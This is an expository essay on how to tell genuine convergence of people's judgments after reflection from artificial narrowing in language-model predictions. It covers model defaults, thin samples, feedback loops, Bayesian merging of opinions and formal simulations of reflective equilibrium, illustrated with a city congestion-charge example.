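# Telling real convergence under reflection from artificial narrowing of predicted values

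## Why a narrower spread of predicted judgments is ambiguous

A predicted reflective judgment is a language model's estimate of how a person or group would judge a question after reflection. Reflection here means reconsidering a judgment with more time, information or argument, alone or with others. It can be anything from sleeping on a decision to spending a weekend in a citizens' assembly. AI developers have a use for these estimates because their models learn partly from human judgments, and most of the judgments they can afford to collect are quick ones. A developer can collect people's immediate judgments, have a language model predict what each person would say after reflection, and train further models on the predictions.

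Predicted judgments tend to vary less than people's own judgments. Narrowing means any fall in the spread of a set of judgments, whatever its cause. Reflection should produce some narrowing, since people who learn the same facts may drop the same mistakes. But some narrowing comes from the predictor rather than from any change in what people think.

### Why developers would predict reflection

Immediate judgments make poor training targets when people would later take them back. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on preferences that change while people use AI systems, points out that an action can satisfy someone now but bring regret later, and that a choice that feels burdensome now can win approval in the end. The paper therefore considers how far a person would still support a course of events when looking back on it from their final preferences, which nobody can observe during training.

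Collecting people's reflective judgments is slow and expensive. If finding the errors in a video lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody can pay for millions of such judgments. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) separates fast judgments, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may need research, experiment and discussion. It proposes collecting many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then using machine learning to predict the missing slow ones. Safety was also a motive, because a system that imitates human decisions is only promising if it imitates the careful ones.

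Such predictions were meant to guide other systems from the start. Evans's slides on the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describe an agent that takes whichever action would earn the highest reward after slow judgment. Signals that are easy to collect, such as quick reactions, help predict that reward. Ought's web page for the project, also titled *Predicting Slow Judgments*, connects the work to "distillation", which means training fast systems to predict the judgments people make with increasing assistance.

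In public consultation, it is similarly tempting to simulate people instead of convening them. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated small-group discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its aim as revealing what a representative slice of the public would think with the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. One such poll, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered American voters in 2019. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) imagine a government agency that instead assigns a language model 10,000 demographic personas, shows them balanced arguments about a tax and records how their answers shift. When they tried the method on the 2019 poll, all five models they tested gave substantially less varied answers than the human participants.

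### Why no answer key exists

Evans and colleagues chose questions with known answers, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms or whether a politician's statement is true, so they could check whether slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones. They were, but by less than expected. There is no known answer to check against for whether a city should tax driving. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which calls language models a "tempting substitute" for real deliberation, makes the same distinction. When several models debate a problem with a verifiable answer, their agreement is evidence that they got it right, but this inference does not carry over to deliberation.

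The judgments people actually make after reflecting are the closest thing to an answer key for these predictions. But collecting them takes a lot of work, which prediction was supposed to avoid, so a developer can check only a small sample of people on a few questions. A person's judgment also may not exist until they reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which describes a system that has users reflect in dialogue with a language model, starts from the view that people in new contexts form their preferences by reflecting rather than simply reporting ones they already had.

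### One histogram, four histories

Suppose 100 residents rate a proposed charge for driving into their city centre, from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). Their immediate ratings are scattered.

| Rating | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, immediate | 2 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Residents, predicted after reflection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

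The immediate ratings have a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.8, while the predicted ratings have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The two residents at 0 form the tail, the rare positions in a distribution. They clean a hospital, start work at five in the morning and have no bus to take.

The narrowing may be real because the residents would learn something decisive. In this case, a neighbouring city has tried the same charge for a year. Traffic fell, though by less than supporters had hoped, and the shops kept their customers. Most of the residents at 2 and 4 had feared for the shops, and those at 10 had expected nearly empty streets, so both groups would settle near 7 after reading the results. The proposal also turns out to exempt anyone who drives in before six, which removes the cleaners' objection. The model predicted all of this correctly.

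The spread may also narrow because the model gave everyone its own default answer. This default, or model prior, is the answer a model tends towards on a question before, or regardless of, the person and arguments it is given. If the prior on congestion charges is 7, the model will return something close to 7 for both a retired driver and a student cyclist. Jang and colleagues found a case of this when they asked the language model GPT-6-sol to choose between more flexible work for parents and higher parental-leave payments. It chose flexible work every time, both without a persona and with 640 detailed Korean personas, while 61% of real survey respondents preferred it. The default can be harder to spot. On a question about climate technology, the model always picked renewable energy without a persona, but only 12% of its personas did, compared with 51% of people. The personas changed the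 answer a great deal but still produced far more agreement than the public shows.

A small sample could also have missed the rare views. Slow judgments cost money, so suppose the developers paid only 20 of the 100 residents to deliberate, saw final ratings between 6 and 8, and fitted the predictor to those. Suppose also that the proposal has no early-morning exemption and that the two cleaners would stay at 0 however long they discussed it. A random sample of 20 would leave out both cleaners about 64% of the time (80/100 × 79/99). The predictor would then have no example of anyone who reflects and still objects, so its histogram would be wrong about the cleaners, who have the most at stake, even though it was right about the other 98 residents.

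In the remaining history, the developers trained the predictor on earlier predictions. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs become training data for the same model or its successors. Suppose the city ran the same exercise last year with an older model, whose predictions ranged from 4 to 9, and the developers trained the current model on them. Answers that were already uncommon in last year's output would become rarer in this year's, and the cluster at 7 would rest on the older model's guesses. Repeated training on model-generated data can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of variety that starts with the rare cases.

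Narrowing is artifactual when it comes from measurement, prediction, sampling or training, with no matching change in what reflecting people would judge. A default answer, a thin sample and recycled predictions all produce it. Even a well-made predictor adds some, because a single best guess for each person leaves out whatever the predictor cannot foresee about them. Causes can also mix. The trial results might account for half of the fall in spread and the model prior for the rest, and the histogram would not show the split.

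A histogram of real post-reflection ratings would not settle the matter by itself, because it doesn't show how each person's rating changed. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups whose opinions converge equally. In one, everybody moves the same proportion of the way towards the mean, so the strongest opponent remains the strongest opponent, which is consistent with conformity. In the other, some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics, which suggests that people reconsidered. The paper calls this reshuffling opinion mixing and measures it by Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 when people's order stays the same. A different group measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), captures whether people agree about the policies to a similar degree as they agree about the considerations.

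Careless answering also changes where people stand relative to one another, so such studies need a control group that answers the same questions twice with no briefing or discussion. In a 2022 deliberative poll across 32 countries, Goyal and colleagues found that the variance of opinion rose on only 2 of 71 questions in the control group but on 28 among the people who deliberated, so answering twice narrowed the spread more reliably than deliberating did.

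### Two opposite mistakes

A developer who treats every narrowing as collapse will try to restore the lost variety, perhaps by stretching the predictions until they are as spread out as the immediate ratings. If the trial results actually caused the narrowing, the stretched predictions will again show 38 residents opposed, largely because of a false fear about shops, and 15 enthusiastic because of a false hope about traffic. About half of the training data would then preserve errors that reflection removes. Making the predictions would also have been pointless, since the developer had the immediate ratings from the beginning.

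The opposite mistake is to treat every narrowing as real convergence. The developer assumes the cluster is the residents' considered view and trains on 100 ratings between 6 and 8. If the two cleaners would have stayed at 0, their objection is missing from the data, and the mean barely reveals the error. With the other 98 people averaging 7, the true mean is 6.86, while the predicted mean is about 7. A model trained on these data that later advises the city has no example showing that early-shift workers object. If the model prior caused the narrowing, the damage goes well beyond two people, because all 100 ratings are then the model's opinion attributed to the residents.

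The loss also affects people within groups that appear well represented. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices from a list of policies 4 to 8% of the time. Two GPT-6-sol personas matched the same way did so 46 to 47% of the time. A developer who checked only that every demographic group appeared in the data would miss this loss.

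### What reason-driven convergence requires

Reason-driven convergence is narrowing that happens because people took in relevant considerations and revised their judgments in response. The considerations must cause the narrowing, so it is not enough that people read an argument and their ratings later moved closer together.

If the ratings changed because of the reasons given, the change should depend on what those reasons were. If the neighbouring city's trial had emptied half the shops, the residents' ratings should have gone down. And if an article on an unrelated subject produces the same cluster at 7, the trial results don't explain the cluster. Wali and Tayyab replaced their policy briefings with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. In both models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the personas' hostility to the opposing party still fell by 0.75 points on a 0–10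 scale. Among voters in the actual poll, who had received policy briefings, it fell by 0.21. A researcher who saw only that the personas had moved in the same direction as the voters might have credited the arguments.

If the residents themselves would converge, another predictor should also show the convergence. When Wali and Tayyab used the proper briefings, GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile, Gemini's became 1.36 points less hostile, and DeepSeek V3's hardly changed. At most one of these results can be a good forecast of the same voters.

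Recurrence is weaker evidence than it looks, though. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller asks when agreement among scientists is a sign of knowledge if nobody can check the answer independently. The agreement could instead come from luck, a shared bias, or motives unrelated to truth. He cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The group's consensus deserves no more credence than the guru's own opinion. A hundred predictions from one model are in much the same position. Adding other models helps to the extent that they do not share the first one's bias, but six models failed together when Jang and colleagues simulated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. After discussion, all six simulations had a majority for halting construction, while 59% of the real participants who took a side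 wanted to resume. Agreement between predictors is therefore only modest evidence for a claimed convergence, although disagreement is strong evidence against it.

The definition also requires that people have answered the minority's considerations and not merely left them out. An objection can vanish from a set of predictions because people heard it and found a reply, or because nobody raised it, and the ratings look the same in both cases. Miller describes a consensus report on atomic radiation that leading geneticists signed for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1956. They masked major disagreements among themselves about safe doses, partly because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. In the city example, an exemption before six answers the cleaners' objection, while a briefing that never mentions night buses only leaves it out. An answer also doesn't have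 to persuade everyone. Real reflection may leave 98 people near 7 and two still at 0.

Evidence can establish why the ratings converged, but it can't fully settle whether the convergence is legitimate, because that is partly a normative question. Suppose a study established that the trial results changed the residents' ratings, that independent predictors foresaw the change and that the cleaners got their exemption. People could still dispute whether one weekend was long enough, who should have chosen the briefing, or whether a gifted speaker at the hearing supplied an argument or just pressure. Another reasonable procedure might have left the same residents at 5. Philosophers disagree about which procedure, if any, has authority, and how much the convergence is worth depends partly on the answer. One well-known proposal is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles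 and particular judgments fit together. Nor does a bad cause prove that the answer is wrong. A model that returns 7 by default may return the rating that careful residents would have reached, just as the broken watch in one of Miller's examples happens to show the right time.

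## Arguments and formal models on how much agreement reflection should produce

A developer who sees predicted judgments cluster together needs some idea of how much agreement to expect from reflection. Theory doesn't support assuming that careful people always end up agreeing, which would make a tight cluster unremarkable and mean that a resident who still objected had stopped thinking too soon. It also doesn't support assuming that reflection never settles anything, which would suggest that any narrowing came from the predictor. People who disagree about facts should often move closer as they share evidence, under conditions that mathematicians have worked out in some detail. People who disagree about values have less reason to converge, and formal models of their reflection produce anything from a modest rise in agreement to almost no shared conclusions.

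### Two people who see the same evidence

Bayesian learning is the standard mathematical account of how a rational person revises a belief. The person starts with a prior probability that a claim is true, expressed as odds. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

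In the congestion charge example, suppose a supporter gives a probability of 0.9 that the city's shops would keep their customers, and a sceptic gives 0.1. Their odds are then 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. Both read four independent reports from the neighbouring city, and both think each report is three times as likely if the shops would keep their customers as if they would not. Together, the reports multiply each person's odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), to 729 to 1 for the supporter and 9 to 1 for the sceptic.

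| Reports read | Supporter | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.250 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.750 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.10 |

The gap shrinks to an eighth of its original size, almost entirely because the sceptic's view changed. The two didn't talk to each other or feel any pressure to agree, so this is the simplest form of convergence driven by reasons.

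This convergence depends on the evidence pointing one way, though. If two reports had favoured the shops and two had counted equally against them, the ratios would have cancelled and left both people where they began. Shared evidence can even move people further apart. Two residents who start at 0.999 and 0.90 and then read four equally strong reports against the shops go through the table in reverse, finishing at 0.9 and 0.1.

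The example also complicates the use of opinion mixing as a sign of reasoning. The supporter's odds remain 81 times the sceptic's throughout, so their order never changes. Goyal and colleagues rightly treat an unchanged order as consistent with conformity, but ideal learning from shared evidence can also leave the order unchanged. An analyst who measured disagreement by the ratio of the odds, rather than by the difference in probabilities, would find no narrowing.

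David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem in 1962 about when two people's forecasts merge as they watch the same endless stream of data. Each person starts with a prior over everything the stream might contain. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, if the second person gives probability zero to every event that the first does, a condition called absolute continuity, then the second person can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will merge. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both people can be certain of this.

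This is a much weaker requirement than having similar priors. Someone who gives the shops a one-in-a-million chance can satisfy it, though they would need fifteen of the reports above to raise their probability above 0.9. Someone who gives them no chance never changes their mind, because multiplying zero odds by anything leaves them at zero. The theorem also describes only what happens as data accumulate forever, so it is little help in predicting what two residents will believe after a weekend's discussion.

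### When people read the evidence differently

People whose forecasts merge may still disagree about what lies behind the data. Two economists, for example, could agree perfectly about what the next hundred studies of a policy will report and still disagree about whether the policy works. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines the difference between these two kinds of agreement.

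In the basic example from Acemoglu and colleagues, the world is in state A or state B, and two people watch a long public sequence of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In the textbook version, both people know how often *a* should appear in each state, so they eventually learn the state from the long-run frequency. Acemoglu and colleagues instead make each person slightly unsure of those frequencies and let them treat every frequency as possible in either state. Both people still learn how often *a* appears, but either state could have produced that frequency, so what each person concludes depends on how likely they thought each state was to produce it.

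Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a tiny doubt of this kind can cause substantial disagreement. For every textbook model, they construct a nearby version in which the doubt is vanishingly small, yet each person is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will end up with substantially different beliefs. Whether this happens depends on how the doubt is distributed. In a standard example, agreement breaks down when the doubt follows a thick-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, which gives extreme surprises relatively more probability, but survives when it follows a thin-tailed one such as the normal.

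It is often reasonable to doubt what a signal means. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there help a candidate for promotion, but 2,000 would make her doubt that the journal is so selective. In the city, a sceptic might suspect that shops which had closed never sent in a report. Each report would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 for him, and he would stay at 0.1. If he thought the council had pressed struggling shopkeepers to write cheerful reports, he might even use a ratio of one third, and four reports would take him from 0.1 to about 0.001. The same reports would still take the supporter to 0.999. Both would have applied Bayes's rule correctly, yet the gap between them would have grown from 0.80 to almost 1.

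Acemoglu and colleagues also show that when the doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs can come arbitrarily close for long periods before they separate. A modest number of signals carries only coarse information, which both people read in much the same way. With far more signals, finer differences in interpretation begin to matter. A survey taken while their beliefs were close would record genuine learning and a genuine fall in disagreement, but more of the same evidence would reverse that fall. A predicted reflective judgment therefore needs a stopping point. A model might correctly predict what people would think "after a weekend with these four reports", but "after reflection" could refer to moments with quite different amounts of agreement.

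### Values and reflective equilibrium

Residents can learn how many people the pollution charge would affect, and by how much, and still disagree about how much cleaner air is worth if two hospital cleaners lose their way of getting to work. A report from the neighbouring city can't settle that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method in which people adjust their principles and judgments to each other in the light of relevant argument and theory. A resident who believes that polluters should pay might notice that this principle means charging the cleaners, and then either amend the principle or accept the charge.

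John Rawls, who made the method of reflective equilibrium famous, favoured a wide version in which a person considers many rival principles and may give up any of their initial judgments. He did not promise that everyone would reach the same equilibrium. He accepted that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the outcome could depend on their initial judgments or on the course of their reflection.

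In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath granted, for the sake of argument, that a person who reflects flawlessly would arrive at a single equilibrium, but they denied that people with different starting points would arrive at the same one. If everybody fits their principles to judgments they already hold, the differences between those judgments can remain. Kelly and McGrath thought this cast doubt on whether reflective equilibrium can justify beliefs, since one might expect a good method of inquiry to bring together rational people who follow it perfectly. Their extreme case is a person who begins with the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required.

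The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that people who reach different equilibria can go back and look for where their reasoning diverged. One of them may find that they made a poor decision along the way and revise it. If both remain content with every step, more than one view may be justified. Scanlon thus accepts that lasting disagreement is possible, and the dispute is about what it means for justification.

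The other objection applies even to people who start with identical judgments. Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson argue that the order of revisions can matter, and that a conflict often has several acceptable repairs. A resident who first considers the cleaners may abandon the principle that polluters should pay, while one who has already used the principle to settle ten other questions may keep it and accept the burden on the cleaners. There is some evidence that order affects real people's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

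If the order in which residents hear considerations affects their final ratings, a model that predicts one post-reflection rating per resident may be estimating something that has no single value. A resident might finish at 4 after hearing about the cleaners first and at 8 after hearing about air quality first. A prediction of 6 leaves out that range, and 100 such predictions make the residents' views look more settled than they are.

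### A formal version of the method

For decades philosophers argued about convergence using informal descriptions of reflective equilibrium, which did not settle what the process would do. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the process into a model that a computer can run. An agent in the model has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts about a subject, and a theory, which is a smaller set of principles meant to imply them. A fixed list of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which.

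Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from the philosophical literature on runaway trolleys:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person, and have her executed, to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
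- A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Many people accept the first three. The fourth is a general principle that implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the one about the switch. An agent who starts with the first three therefore cannot adopt the principle without changing something.

The model resolves such conflicts by giving every combination of commitments and theory a score:

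Score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the agent's current commitments. Systematicity rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. Faithfulness measures how close the current commitments remain to the initial ones. Freivogel's main setting is the weights on these three measures, which must add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that scores best given its commitments, then the commitments that score best given the theory, and repeats both steps until neither improves the score. DebateLab@KIT's *computational philosophy projects*, a web page from the research group of one of the model's creators, notes that the process always stops.

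In the trolley example, the agent adopts the general principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. The single principle is economical, so it does well on systematicity. Rejecting the verdict about the switch makes the agent's commitments match the theory completely. It also reduces faithfulness, but this matters little because faithfulness has less than a fifth of the weight of account. Someone who cared more about their original judgments might have kept the verdict and looked for another principle. The list of arguments alone does not determine the outcome.

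### How much agreement the simulations produce

Freivogel used the model to test the objection that differences in starting points survive reflection. He randomly generated 13,000 sets of arguments, each relating seven sentences and their negations, and gave two agents different random commitments on every set, for 26,000 runs in total. He looked only at full equilibria, in which the score is the highest possible and the theory implies exactly what the agent accepts, because a critic cannot blame the method for results that fall short of the method's own standards. About half the runs (13,621) reached at least one full equilibrium.

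A single agent could reach more than one full equilibrium, because the program followed both revisions when two scored equally well. This happened in 23% of the successful runs. Among the 2,444 pairs of agents in which each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, both agents had the same one in 648 pairs (27%).

Weaker kinds of agreement did increase. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if an agent could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end, but reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. In those cases, the principles that could have accommodated both agents were too complicated to be attractive, so each agent chose a simpler theory that conflicted with the other's.

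The rise in compatibility from 7% to 31% overstates how far the agents moved towards each other. Freivogel explains in a note that the program allowed agents to begin with sets of commitments that were self-contradictory once the arguments were taken into account, and a self-contradictory set is incompatible with every other set. Full equilibrium removes such contradictions, so some of the rise comes from agents making their own views consistent.

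Freivogel's other measure, similarity, compares two agents sentence by sentence. It assigns two penalty points if they contradict each other, one if only one of them takes a position, and none otherwise. Mean similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 means identical commitments. With seven sentences the maximum penalty is 14 points, so the average pair's penalty fell by about 1.5 points, which is less than the two points for a single contradiction.

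In a separate set of runs, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and started agents from every possible combination of commitments that avoided flat contradiction. In the median case, the 870 starting positions that led to full equilibria produced only 22 different end positions. Yet in all 30 sets, for each of the seven sentences, at least one agent ended up accepting it and at least one ended up rejecting it. Whether an observer reports drastic narrowing or no loss therefore depends on whether they count overall positions or check that both answers to each question survived.

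In a passage that Freivogel quotes, the philosopher Michael DePaul predicts that reflection will lead people to "a small number of alternative moral views with significant differences". The simulations support this prediction over the claim that reflection leaves disagreement untouched, at least for very small problems. Realistic problems are far larger. Freivogel points to a published application of reflective equilibrium with easily more than 100 elements, which would create more possible positions than any computer could search and more opportunities for ties.

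### Why another model finds so little agreement

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different simulation and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone proposes a new thought experiment, and accept or reject each one.

Each case is a row of yes-or-no features. An agent's principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still be acceptable. For the congestion charge, the features might be whether a scheme exempts early drivers, spends its income on buses, starts with a trial and gives residents a discount. Suppose two residents share the same ideal scheme, with the exemption, the buses and the trial but no discount (YYYN), and both tolerate one difference. They then consider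 a scheme with the buses, the trial and a discount but no exemption (NYYY). It differs from their ideal in two features, so their principle rejects it, but both feel strongly that it is acceptable.

The smallest repair is to change one feature of the ideal. One resident drops the exemption (NYYN) and the other adds the discount (YYYY), so both can now accept the new scheme. They still agree about every scheme they have discussed. But a trial with no exemption, no buses and no discount (NNYN) would differ from the first resident's ideal in one feature and from the second's in three. The first resident would accept it and the second would reject it, although they began with the same principle and intuitions and considered the same cases in the same order.

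Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten such agents, who could also adjust their tolerance, suppress an intuition or postpone a difficult case. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. When they all started with the same principle, reflection generally drove them apart, and it drove them further apart the more intuitions they had, because each clash between an intuition and a principle was another point at which they could diverge.

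The agents did well only when they had a lot in common. In the most favourable runs, they shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts and a ranking of features by importance, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and met the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to share so much. Giving the agents intuitions organised around a common necessary feature also helped, but only when they had few intuitions.

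Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results differ from Freivogel's partly because the two studies measure agreement differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter count distinct equilibria, so two agents whose principles differ on a single case count as disagreeing. By a similarly strict standard, Freivogel's pairs agreed only 27% of the time. His more encouraging figures measure partial agreement, which a count of distinct equilibria does not capture.

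The two models also make different assumptions. Freivogel's agents consider every sentence and argument at each step and can reverse any earlier judgment, so order matters only when two options tie. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, a case stays where the agent first put it and every later revision has to respect that choice, so an early accident becomes permanent. Freivogel's agents also all prefer theories that explain much with little, which narrows the range of theories they might adopt. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents have no such preference and will keep any principle that fits the cases so far. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against asking which model is better, because the two represent different activities. A resident who studies a complete briefing over a weekend is somewhat closer to Freivogel's agents, and one who picks up arguments over several years is closer to Baumgaertner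 and Lassiter's.

The agents don't talk to each other in either model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would bring agents together much more quickly, and that influential agents would reduce the number of final positions. That seems plausible, but agreement that comes from an influential member of the group would look the same as conformity.

### Shared arguments or shared standards

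The two agents in each of Freivogel's pairs had the same arguments and the same scoring weights, which set how much they valued being systematic and staying true to their first judgments. Their agreement could have come from the shared arguments, as it might among residents who learn from a common briefing. It could also have come from the shared weights, in which case Freivogel built in some of it by giving the agents the same priorities.

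His checks with other weights give a partial answer. The two agents have identical arguments in every row below, and only the weights change between rows. The initial figures vary because each row includes only pairs that reached full equilibrium under its weights.

| Account / systematicity / faithfulness | Pairs with the same single outcome | Compatible pairs, before and after | Mean similarity, before and after |
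|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 34% | 18% → 57% | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 27% | 7% → 31% | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 31% | 5% → 31% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.25 | 24% | 13% → 30% | 0.56 → 0.57 |
| 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 | 15% | 13% → 23% | 0.54 → 0.55 |

When agents give their initial judgments a lot of weight, as in the last two rows, sharing every argument raises their mean similarity by only 0.01. When they give those judgments little weight, it rises by 0.06 to 0.11. So sharing arguments does little to bring these agents together unless they are also all willing to let arguments override their initial judgments.

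Freivogel attributes the rise in agreement to systematicity, and the share of compatible pairs is highest where systematicity has the most weight. However, the table does not isolate the effect of systematicity. From the second row to the fourth, the weight on account stays at 0.55 while systematicity gains the weight that faithfulness loses, so either change could explain the difference. Among the three rows with faithfulness at 0.10, similarity at the end does not rise steadily with systematicity.

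More importantly, none of these runs gave the two members of a pair different weights. Comparing pairs that share arguments but not weights with pairs that share weights but not arguments would show how much agreement depends on common standards. Without those runs, Freivogel's figures show what happens to people who already agree about how to reason, which may make the method look better than it is. The figures also may not hold under other settings of the model. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants, and found that the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences that they drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform.

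The same ambiguity arises when a single language model predicts how 100 residents would reflect. The model may represent each resident's starting view correctly and give all of them the same accurate briefing, yet resolve every conflict by its own standard for a sensible compromise. The predictions would then converge more than the residents would, because some residents would rather accept a less orderly set of principles than give up a conviction. This narrowing would be artificial even though every argument in the simulation was real and relevant.

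### Expecting agreement on some questions only

Some thinkers build only partial agreement into their proposals. In his later work, Rawls hoped that citizens with different religions and moral philosophies could reach an overlapping consensus, accepting the same basic principles of justice for different reasons while their views on how to live stayed as varied as before. On this view, a forecast could be right if it showed citizens agreeing about religious toleration, but would be suspect if it also showed them agreeing about religion.

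Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should try to achieve. He suggested that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. He expected some of these extrapolated wishes to converge and others to diverge, and he wanted the AI to act on the ones that cohere. The proposal therefore depends on telling the two kinds apart, because an extrapolation that created false agreement would allow the AI to act where people would have remained divided. Yudkowsky did not measure how many wishes would converge or diverge.

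### What an observer of one narrowing can infer

None of these results shows whether the residents' predicted ratings narrowed too much. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns an endless stream of data, and a gain of 0.11 in similarity between simulated agents does not translate into points on a rating scale. So an observer cannot use them to calculate how much the ratings should converge, subtract that from the predicted convergence, and attribute the remainder to the predictor.

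The observer can do better by asking what the residents disagreed about. If most of them differed over whether the shops would survive, and trusted the neighbouring city's figures, Bayesian learning predicts a large fall in spread. If they agreed about the shops but differed over how much to ask of the cleaners, such a large fall would be surprising. The developer could record this expectation before running the predictor, perhaps by asking residents which facts would change their minds. If ratings then narrowed just as much among residents who objected on principle, that would count against the predictions.

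Near-unanimity among people with very different starting points needs an explanation, because agents in both simulations rarely reached identical conclusions unless they had a lot in common. For the residents, the common factor could be one decisive piece of evidence or the model that produced all 100 predictions. Theory also allows for two cleaners to remain at 0, but it does not predict whether they will.

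The spread of beliefs can shrink by the same amount because people share evidence, because they share standards, or because their beliefs have come together temporarily and will later separate. To distinguish the effect of shared standards from that of shared evidence, a researcher would have to vary one and hold the other fixed. For example, the simulated residents could all read the same reports but differ in how stubbornly they hold to their first judgments.

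## Statistical causes of narrowing that involve no change of mind

The spread of ratings can shrink even if no resident changes their mind. This can happen because a model reports averages, because people answer more carefully, or because some people or views drop out of the data. Chance can also make extreme opinions appear to soften.

To see how large these effects can be, suppose reflection changes nothing, so the residents' ratings of the congestion charge have, in round numbers, a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.0 both before and after. The arithmetic is easier with the variance, which is the standard deviation squared (here 9), because variances from unrelated sources can be added together.

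### Predictions that report an average

Suppose the developer's model has only one fact about each resident, whether they drive to work, and half of them do. After reflection, drivers would give an average rating of 4.36 and everyone else an average of 7.64, though ratings would still vary widely within each group. The model has the same information about everyone in a group, so its best single guess for each person is the group's average. These predictions have a standard deviation of only 1.64.

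The law of total variance describes what went missing:

Total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

9 = 2.7 + 6.3

A model that predicts averages reproduces the 2.7 and leaves out the 6.3, so it explains 30% of the total variance of 9. A model is calibrated if the people who receive a given prediction average that rating. For any calibrated model, even one with thousands of facts about each resident, the variance of the predictions equals the share of variance the model explains times the true variance. A developer who compared these predictions with the immediate ratings would see the standard deviation fall from 3.0 to 1.64, and might mistake a drop caused by the model's lack of information for agreement among the residents.

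For individual opinions, 30% is optimistic. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, studied a survey that put the same questions to about 2,000 people twice, roughly four weeks apart. They measured how far each person's answer departed from the average answer to that question. A standard statistical model, trained on other participants' answers, explained about 15% of the variance in these departures. Calibrated predictions that explain 15% of the variance have a standard deviation only 39% as large as that of the actual departures. Only 61% of the variance persisted from one occasion to the next, so even with perfect information about people's lasting views, the standard deviation of calibrated predictions would be at most 78% of the actual one.

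The language model that Ahn and colleagues tested on this survey captured about 5% of the variance in people's answers, so calibrated predictions would have had about 23% of the human standard deviation. On the median question, the model's predictions had 58% of it. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the predictions varied too little to represent the public, yet more than their accuracy justified. Much of their variation did not match real differences between people.

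A developer can try to restore the missing variance by having the model output a full distribution of possible ratings for each resident, then drawing one rating at random from it. If the distributions are right, the draws have a variance of 2.7 + 6.3 = 9, the same as the real ratings. International school tests such as PISA use such draws, called plausible values, to estimate how ability varies across a population. *What can we learn from plausible values* proves that draws from the correct distributions recover the population's distribution, but points out that in practice nobody knows the correct distributions.

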